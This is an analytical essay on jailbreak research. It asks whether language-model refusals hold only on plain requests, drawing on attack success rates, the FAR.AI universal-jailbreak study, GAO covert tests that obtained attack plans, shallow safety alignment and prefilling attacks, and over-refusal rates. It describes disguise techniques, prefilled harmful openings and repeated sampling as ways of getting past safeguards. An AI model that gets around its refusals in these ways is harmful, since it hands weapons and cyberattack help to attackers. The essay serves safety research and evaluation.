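# Whether a model's safety filter can be robust on surface requests while its underlying reasoning remains exploitable

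## What counts as the filter and what counts as the reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train these models on vast collections of writing, then train them again to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. A direct request is a harmful request stated plainly, and most current models refuse most of them. A jailbreak is an input built to get the model to help anyway. One kind, the structured reasoning attack, embeds the harmful goal in a task that the model must work through in steps. Some models that refuse the direct request will complete the task.

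The claim that a model has a sound safety filter on top of unsound reasoning may be right, but it changes depending on what "filter" and "reasoning" mean. In this field, "filter" has two meanings and "reasoning" has at least three.

### How a model writes and how it learns to refuse

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, and only what is on the board carries over. The model usually picks tokens partly at random, so it can refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next.

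The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers show it sample answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. Refusals come mostly from this later stage. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they build their own jailbreaks and train the model to handle them. The result is trained refusal, a learned habit of declining harmful requests. This habit is stored in the same numerical weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than written in as a rule. Like that knowledge, it generalises, sometimes badly, from examples.

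Refusal training can generalise badly by causing over-refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that training models to decline harmful requests also makes them decline harmless ones with similar surface features. Changing the content of the training examples can reduce this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the stock statement of refusal in such examples from the reason given for it, and models trained on the reasons alone answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

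### Two things called a safety filter

A chatbot includes software besides its model. ChatGPT, for example, wraps several models, including GPT-5, in a chat interface, web access and other software. That software can include an outer filter, a separate classifier that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) turn to such monitoring because, they write, current methods of training a model to reject harmful queries are not robust enough.

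A trained refusal and a block by an outer filter can look much the same to the user. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, distinguished them by the status codes returned with each response. Of 7,664 test prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, an outer filter blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. Someone counting refusals without the status codes would have attributed about twice as many to the model as it actually wrote.

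Some outer filters, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), use the model's own internal signals, which blurs the line between filter and reasoning. They still count as outer filters because they can stop an answer but don't change the model's tendency to write it.

### Three things called reasoning

The most visible candidate for the reasoning is the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the model as sampling the trace token by token until it produces a marker that ends the thinking, then sampling the answer based on both the user's question and the trace. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answers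 "sugar cube" and defends that answer, while a model with one goes through the clues, tries a pencil and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean.

A trace is a poor record of what the model computed, even though it reads like an explanation. Levy and colleagues collect experiments in which traces left out factors that had changed the answer, and others in which models reached correct answers after irrelevant traces. They illustrate the point with a program that produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by computing each new number from the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers written down to reach 42, but those numbers don't explain how it got there. Some experimental models, such as the "continuous thought" models in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), leave no readable trace because they feed their internal states back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning.

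Another candidate is the model's internal computation. Between reading a text and choosing the next token, a model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers read these with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property. A basic probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the text as harmful if the total passes a threshold. A related method averages the activations over a few hundred harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and how far a new prompt lies along it is used to measure harmfulness. Such measurements are the main evidence on harm recognition, which means that the model registers a request as harmful, whether or not it then refuses. However, a probe can show that information is present in the activations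 without showing that the model uses it.

The last candidate is the ability to combine pieces into a whole. A model can have this ability with or without a reasoning trace, and researchers test it by behaviour alone, supplying the parts and checking whether the model produces the whole. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users sometimes obtain harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps. If the user puts the steps back together, the model may never have seen anything worth refusing, but if the model does it, the harmful whole appears in its own output, and one can fairly ask why it did not stop.

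### A rule that holds until someone sets a riddle

Suppose a shop gives a new assistant one instruction about discounts, which is never to reveal this week's code, PLUM. Customers ask for the code, some politely and some rudely, and the assistant refuses every time. Then a customer asks a riddle. Three people bring identical baskets to the till today, and the first types PEAR, the second PLUM and the third FIG. Who pays least? The assistant answers that the second person does, which reveals the code.

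The customer now has the code, although nobody asked for it and the assistant never said it. If a manager had tested the assistant by asking for the code outright, it would have passed. The shop's version of an outer filter is a supervisor who listens for the word PLUM in the assistant's replies, and that supervisor would have heard nothing wrong.

It is harder to say why the assistant slipped. Perhaps it didn't realise that solving the riddle would give the code away. Perhaps it did, but understood the instruction as a rule about people asking for codes and didn't apply it to a riddle. Or perhaps it realised only after it had started to answer. A customer couldn't tell these explanations apart, but they call for different remedies: teaching the assistant to see what answering a riddle would reveal, restating the rule, or training it to stop mid-sentence.

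### How researchers count

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. It sounds like a simple fraction. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out what it usually contains:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one successful answer in K tries) ÷ (all requests)

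An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of tries, K. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

The reported success rate also depends, less visibly, on the judge that decides what counts as a success. The crudest judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A stricter one, built on the published StrongREJECT instructions, gives every refusal a zero and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are. It rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them, and counts anything above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes. Nguyen and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to attacks that translate requests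 into rarely used languages. The phrase search reported 96.0% success and the stricter judge 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 answers had only translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the success rate means different things across studies, and even within a single study.

Counting refusals has the same problem. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance based on what the model delivered, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then help. Jordan had two judge models label every answer and counted a refusal only when both agreed. GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of the prompts by that standard, compared with 32.8% when refusals were counted by searching for refusal phrases at the start of its answers.

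An attack success rate also needs a baseline, which is the rate of harmful answers to the same requests asked directly. Subtracting the baseline from the attack success rate gives the robustness gap. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure the same quantity as the fall in the share of acceptable answers. A small gap is not enough by itself because, in their words, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". It should therefore be read alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. That rate depends heavily on the prompts. Across the six models that Jordan screened, it ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older test set, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on the newer FalseReject.

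### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for a split between filter and reasoning runs in four steps.

1. The model refuses nearly all direct requests.
2. It answers many of the same requests when someone restructures them.
3. It recognises the harm in both cases.
4. So its refusals track the surface of a request and not its understanding of it.

The premise that a model refuses direct requests fails if plain asking often works, or if the refusals come from an outer filter. It is less secure than commonly assumed. Li and colleagues put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, some of them a few generations old, and the models complied 21% of the time, mostly in full. Among the newer models that Jordan tested in August 2026, Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Opus 5 refused only 59.7%, but an outer filter had already stopped another 34.6%,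 so the model refused about nine in ten of the prompts that reached it. The premise can also fail when requests are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 direct requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and their stricter judge found no successful answers when each request was made once. When they made each request 100 times in the same wording, half of the requests got at least one successful answer.

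**Answering restructured requests.** An apparent success may be false because a lenient judge accepted a junk answer, like the translations above, or because the restructuring turned the request into a milder one that deserved an answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how to rule out the second possibility. Karne had the same requests written in blunter and softer wording, had human annotators confirm that the intent had not changed, and graded each answer against the original request. Most of the answers were still harmful.

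**Recognising the harm.** The idea that a model can register harm without refusing draws on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found distinct internal directions for the two. This does not establish that a model registers harm in any particular attack. The idea fails for attacks that lower the model's internal harm signal along with its refusal. Karne found that as the wording softened, the target model's harm signal fell and it answered. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some jailbreaks left the harm signal high and others lowered it, but that even then a harm signal could return while the model was already writing its answer. A claim that a model recognises harm therefore needs to specify when it does so.

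**From surface to understanding.** The conclusion does not necessarily follow even if everything before it is true. A model might understand a request and refuse because of that understanding, but too weakly to keep it from completing a half-finished task. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this directly by varying harm and wording separately, and found that refusals tracked actual harm far more than alarming words. Jordan's results hint at the same thing for prompts that are not clearly harmful. He took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases, which is hard to explain if the models were reacting to topic words.

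Yet Karne's softened requests suggest the opposite, most likely because "surface" includes both alarming vocabulary and how plainly a request states its aim. A model can see past the vocabulary and still depend heavily on being told the aim.

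## How far refusal falls between plain and disguised requests

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gave four companies' leading models the same harmful requests, both plainly and in disguise. The study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), uses 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals make a harmful purpose obvious. The other half give no purpose but ask for technical details that have little use except to cause harm, so the study also gives some idea of how much a model's refusal depends on being told the purpose.

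### Plain requests

Timm and colleagues sent every goal to every model ten times without disguise, and counted a goal as answered if any of the ten replies was relevant, usable and harmful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 goals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15, of which seven were radiological and nuclear, four were on explosives, three on cyberattacks and one on biology. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model, domain and type of goal, the model answered none of the 36 goals.

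All 17 answered goals came from the half that gives no purpose. When the purpose was obvious, no model gave a harmful answer in any of its ten tries. That fits Karne's finding that a model became more willing to answer as the wording of a request softened. But the goals without a purpose are also more technical, so the difference may not be due to the missing purpose alone.

The premise that models refuse direct requests holds up well here, at least for weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put most of their effort. The evidence that models are trained to refuse is weaker, because an outer filter blocked every direct request to Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

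The premise is also weaker for agents, models that act through tools instead of only replying. Arena, a company that ranks models, published its first safety ranking of agents in December 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model ought to refuse them. Arena gave 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each request five times in an environment cut off from the internet.

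On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs. The most cautious model, Inkling 2 Small, complied in 3.6% of runs and the least cautious, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in 44.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's because the models and harms differ and some users may already have disguised their requests. Still, they are too high for anyone to assume, without measuring, that a model refuses plain requests.

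### The same requests in disguise

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some components wrap the request in a story or an unfinished document, some claim authority the user does not have, and others encode or translate the text. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, chose another 500. All 1,500 were fixed scripts that did not adapt to the model's replies.

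Trying every attack on every goal and all four models would have taken more than two million runs, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. For each model, they first tried each attack on eight goals in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight, they tried it on 24 new goals in that domain, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's goals, or 54 of the 72. The screening probably missed few universal attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of goals has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

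The table sets the results beside the direct requests. It counts an attack once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Direct requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
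| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The robustness gap is very large for Grok and Gemini. Grok answered seven of the 72 radiological and nuclear goals (about 10%) when asked directly, and at least one attack raised that to 75% or more, a gap of at least 65 percentage points. In chemistry, where neither model answered any direct request, the gap is at least 75 points for both. These gaps are for the best attacks, and 937 of the 1,000 random attacks on Grok did not reach 75% in any domain. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the red-teamer's attacks reached the 75% threshold 77% of the time against Grok and 46% of the time against Gemini.

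The gap also varies by subject within a model. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for either Grok or Gemini, but it found some for both in each of the other four domains. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology when the red-teamer chose the attacks. Grok 4.5 had none, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in the other domains. SpaceXAI's changes seem to have protected biology without making the model harder to jailbreak in general.

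The costs are rough estimates, and they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, while a method in the technical report that discounts near-duplicate attacks puts it at $206. The announcement also overstates the $58 attack by describing it as one that worked in every domain. The $58 is the price of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok had no universal jailbreak in biology. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since it stayed the same whenever Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

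The study found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that a large gap is avoidable. It also found none for the models they replaced, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some gap may remain, however, because the count would not include an attack that worked on half of a domain's goals, and the study left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be much stronger. The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

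### Whether the models know that the goals are harmful

A model might answer a disguised request because it never considered the request harmful. To rule this out, Timm and colleagues asked four models only to label each of 360 goals as harmful or harmless. The models chose "harmful" in 1,439 of 1,440 cases. The exception was an explosives goal that Grok labelled harmless.

That number is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because the researchers counted a blocked or refused labelling attempt as a harmful label. If an outer filter stopped the question, the result still counted as recognition even though the model had not assessed it. Since a filter had blocked all of Fable 5's direct requests, many of its 360 harmful labels may also be blocks. The check also used only harmful goals, so a model that labelled everything harmful would have scored just as well.

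The check is more informative for Grok, because filters blocked few of the direct requests to it outside chemistry and biology. Most of its labels in the other domains therefore probably came from the model itself. It labelled all but one of the goals in those domains harmful, yet it answered 14 of them when asked directly. Grok thus seems to answer some undisguised requests that it classifies as harmful.

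Even a perfect result would cover only half of what the argument needs, because the models labelled only the plain goals, not the disguised versions. A model that recognises a harmful goal when asked about it may still miss that goal in a disguised request.

### What government investigators found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tried something closer to what a real attacker would do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators tried to get two of the platforms to help plan an attack with a homemade bomb, and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. They assigned the scenarios at random, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

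Safeguards were triggered on all four platforms, which declined the request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators then got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a detailed plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

In each test, the safeguards triggered first and the platform still ended up helping, so the results show a gap between detecting a harmful request and refusing to help with it, not just weak protection. But the investigators tested each of the four platforms only once, so the results give no success rate, and GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan. The information in the plans was not new, although GAO argues that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies told GAO that they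 had improved their safeguards since the tests.

GAO and FAR.AI measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though Claude and ChatGPT gave in to GAO's investigators and resisted FAR.AI's attacks. GAO's investigators needed one success per platform and could keep adjusting their approach for hours, while a FAR.AI attack had to work on 54 of 72 goals from a fixed script. A system can resist every reusable attack in a large collection and still give in to a patient person with one goal. The platforms also ran earlier models in the spring, which may also have contributed to the difference.

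### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

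These rates are low, but they are per attempt, and at 1.4% an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success in 50 independent tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one version of an attack will probably stop similar ones. A company may also suspend the account long before the fiftieth try. These figures can't be used to tell whether Gemini has improved since July, because Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different attacks and different definitions of success.

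They also lack a baseline of plain requests, so they are attack success rates, not robustness gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a December 2026 index that includes requests both with and without common adversarial techniques. But its headline score combines results on both kinds of request with the model's willingness to answer harmless requests, so two models with the same score could have very different gaps.

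Open-weight models can be much weaker. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain.

### Whether attacked models still answer well

One objection to all these results is that the answers a jailbreak gets may be poor. A model that has to decode a strange text or keep up a role while it answers might make more mistakes, and a wrong answer about a weapon is less dangerous than a right one. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. The objection applies especially to FAR.AI's study, whose graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

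*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measures how much jailbreaks reduce a model's competence. The researchers asked Claude models biology questions with known answers, both plainly and inside 28 different jailbreaks. They chose harmless questions so that refusals wouldn't interfere with the measurement. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

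The table gives average accuracy on two of the five tests: WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions and needs the most reasoning. The last column is the share of normal accuracy that the models lost, averaged over all five tests.

| Model | WMDP Bio: plain, jailbroken | GPQA Diamond: plain, jailbroken | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
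| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2%, 55.1% | 64.6%, 39.1% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5%, 73.8% | 70.2%, 51.4% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4%, 77.8% | 74.2%, 56.6% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5%, 82.4% | 83.3%, 68.5% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7%, 83.5% | 85.9%, 70.9% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9%, 87.8% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 8% |

The jailbreak tax, the drop in performance when a model is jailbroken, falls steadily as models become more capable, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did when asked plainly. An attacker would therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger model than by finding a weaker one that answers freely.

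The objection is stronger for tasks that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing a model's accuracy when it answers at once with its accuracy when it reasons first. Reasoning first adds about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, the recall test, and 25 on GPQA Diamond, the reasoning test. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests.

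Even the strongest model scores lower when jailbroken. On CloningScenarios, a test of multi-step laboratory problems, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The drop was larger on longer tasks. When a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks, nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-and-answer tests. The agent results are preliminary because the agents often dropped the disguise partway through.

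Most of the lost accuracy comes from jailbreaks that hide the question in a code, which weaker models often fail to decode. These make up 19 of the 28 jailbreaks. With jailbreaks that rely on role-play or injected instructions, every model more capable than Haiku 4.5 loses less than 10% of its accuracy. The most effective attack on Anthropic's filters also caused one of the smallest losses, about 2% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

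So the tax does not make a jailbroken model safe. It might reduce the danger from a long, difficult project, but it does little for requests for facts or short explanations. The evidence is limited because Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and had to assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters.

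### How general the gap is, and how much of it involves reasoning

Models commonly refuse disguised requests less often than plain ones, but the size of the gap varies enormously. Attackers succeed against DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly every time, while 1,500 scripted attacks produced no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A large gap is therefore not a property of language models in general. Even the strongest systems have some gap, though, since GAO's investigators got past safeguards in an afternoon or a long day.

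General capability explains little of the difference either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that his team broke every system it tested, but that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering effort.

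None of these figures measures structured reasoning attacks separately. FAR.AI's components include stories, false authority, translation and encoding alongside document and code completion, and a single attack often combines several. GAO mentions only common techniques. Gray Swan groups its attacks by whether they take one message or several, not by whether the model must reason. A claim of authority can work by making a request look permitted, without giving the model a problem to solve. When such an attack succeeds, it shows that the refusal was weak but is no evidence that the weakness was in the model's reasoning.

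Encoded requests are harder to classify. The model has to work out what the text means before it can answer, so in one sense the attack depends on its reasoning. In an audit of one test, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A more capable model can therefore understand more disguised requests, which means there are more it needs to refuse. Once decoded, though, the text may be an ordinary harmful request, as plain as the ones the model refuses. In a structured reasoning attack, the model may never see such a request, because the harmful content appears only as it completes the task. A success rate that combines both kinds of attack can establish that disguise defeats refusal, but not how often the model's own reasoning causes the refusal to fail.

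## Refusal that depends on the first few words

Each token depends on the text so far, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. Training a model to refuse may therefore change little more than how its answers begin. If so, the model would reliably refuse plain requests, but little would stop it from complying once an answer had begun some other way.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment. They define alignment as shallow if safety training changes a model's choice of words mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed that training affects the start of an answer most, but they turned this observation into a single explanation for several kinds of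 jailbreak.

### A worked example

Suppose a model opens 99% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal and always sticks to it. When it opens in any other way, it goes on to help 90% of the time. Its harmful rate on direct requests is then:

share of answers without a refusal at the start × share of those that go on to help = 1% × 90% = 0.9%

Suppose a model starts 1% of its answers to harmful requests without a refusal, and 90% of those answers are harmful. Its overall harmful rate is 0.9%. If an attack makes every answer start without a refusal, the harmful rate rises to 90%, a robustness gap of 89.1 percentage points. The attack does this without changing the 90% chance that an answer is harmful once it starts without a refusal.

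A second model might also open with a refusal 99% of the time but help after only 5% of its other openings. It would give harmful answers to 0.05% of direct requests and 5% of requests under the same attack, making it far safer than the first model. Testing with direct requests would hardly reveal this difference, because the first model has about a 40% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 100 requests.

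Real gaps can be even larger. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI (2026) found that the open-weight model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of direct requests, but to as many as 99.4% under an attack on the opening of its answers.

The example makes the doubtful assumption that a model helps equally often after an opening it generated and after one an attacker imposed. The two rates could differ because the requests a model fails to refuse without an imposed opening are probably milder than average.

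### Measuring where training changed the model

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had only been pre-trained. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. At each token position in these answers, both versions of a model received the same request and the answer up to that point, and each gave a probability for every possible next token.

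The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. At position k it is:

KL(k) = sum over all tokens v of p_trained(v) × ln(p_trained(v) ÷ p_base(v))

Both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero when the two versions assign the same probabilities, and large when the trained version often picks tokens that the base version rarely picks.

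In a hypothetical case of shallow alignment, the trained model from the example opens with a refusal 99% of the time and its base version 30% of the time. If we count only "refusal" and "anything else" as options, the divergence at the opening is 1.14. After a bad start, the trained version turns to a refusal 10% of the time and the base version 5%, so the divergence there is only 0.02.

The real models showed the same pattern. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat version continued it much as the base version would have.

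This doesn't prove that the change in the opening makes the chat versions refuse. Unlike the base versions, they were also trained to follow instructions in general, and earlier researchers had found that differences fade similarly outside safety. Qi and colleagues therefore also changed the openings directly.

The chat versions nearly always refused in stock phrases. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with phrases like these, the models gained most of the protection that safety training provides against direct requests, without having had any. The base Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the base Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

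The reverse also held, though less completely. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the chat version of Llama gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, the rate rose to 57.0%. Some resistance evidently remained beyond the opening, but the judge counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, so these figures exclude milder failures.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful responses to direct requests from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of a response and a weak penalty on changes to later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. Because the penalty mainly protected those five tokens, this is good evidence that refusals of direct requests depend on the opening of the response.

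Shallow alignment may also explain why Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2-7B by repeating direct requests word for word. A model that picks its tokens partly at random will sometimes not open with its usual refusal, and then little else prevents a harmful answer.

### Why training changes so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that models learn from. People who write sample answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Later in training, the model learns from scores on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts to help with a harmful request, so it has few chances to learn to stop partway.

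In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a reason that applies even to the later words of a refusal. A model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, for any small number ε, there is a point in the answer after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε.

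A model learns little from a token that it already predicts well. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a sample refusal a probability of 1% and each later word 95%. The usual training penalty for a token is −ln(p), where p is its probability, so the penalty is 4.6 for the first word and about 0.05 for each later word. The base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so it mostly has to learn when to start one.

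Lyu and colleagues analyze two common training methods, one that imitates sample answers and one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They prove that at late positions in an answer, the effect of a small change in the model's weights on its next-token probabilities is at most C × √(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. If ε is tiny, training barely changes what the model does at those positions.

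In real models, however, ε isn't tiny. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, their limit equals C, a limit that would hold for any model, consistent or not. The proof therefore doesn't establish that training these models must produce shallow alignment. The measurements still support the weaker claim that later tokens are easier to predict and so provide less training signal.

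*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem more directly to token position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so training adjusts how the model handles them based on many predictions across the answer, whereas a late token contributes only through its own prediction. If position were the main obstacle, it should be hard to teach a model to refuse late in an answer, but if predictability is the obstacle, a refusal in an unexpected place should teach the model a great deal, however late it comes.

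### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They built examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it came after a randomly chosen 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless requests with answers it had given before this training.

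The table gives attack success rates for the chat version of Llama-2-7B before and after this training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are two other sets of harmful requests.

| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
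| Computer-optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, as expected if the training deepened the alignment. The model lost little general quality. Its answers beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training.

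These results support the explanation, especially because the training also helped against attacks it did not include. They also suggest that the obstacle to late refusal is predictability rather than position, since the model learned to refuse late. But the optimised text still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, so either the training only partly fixed the weakness or some of that attack's success has another cause.

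Later tests suggest that recovery training was an incomplete fix. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models with this kind of training much longer bad starts. At 500 tokens, the models refused only about 40% of the time on average, even though their activations still contained a signal of harm. A recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 did somewhat better, refusing 47% to 61% of the time on four test sets, compared with at most 1.3% without the training. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that dropped the subject without saying so. Still, the decline in refusals suggests that the models learned to recover from bad starts of roughly the length they had practised on, rather than to stop whenever an answer becomes harmful.

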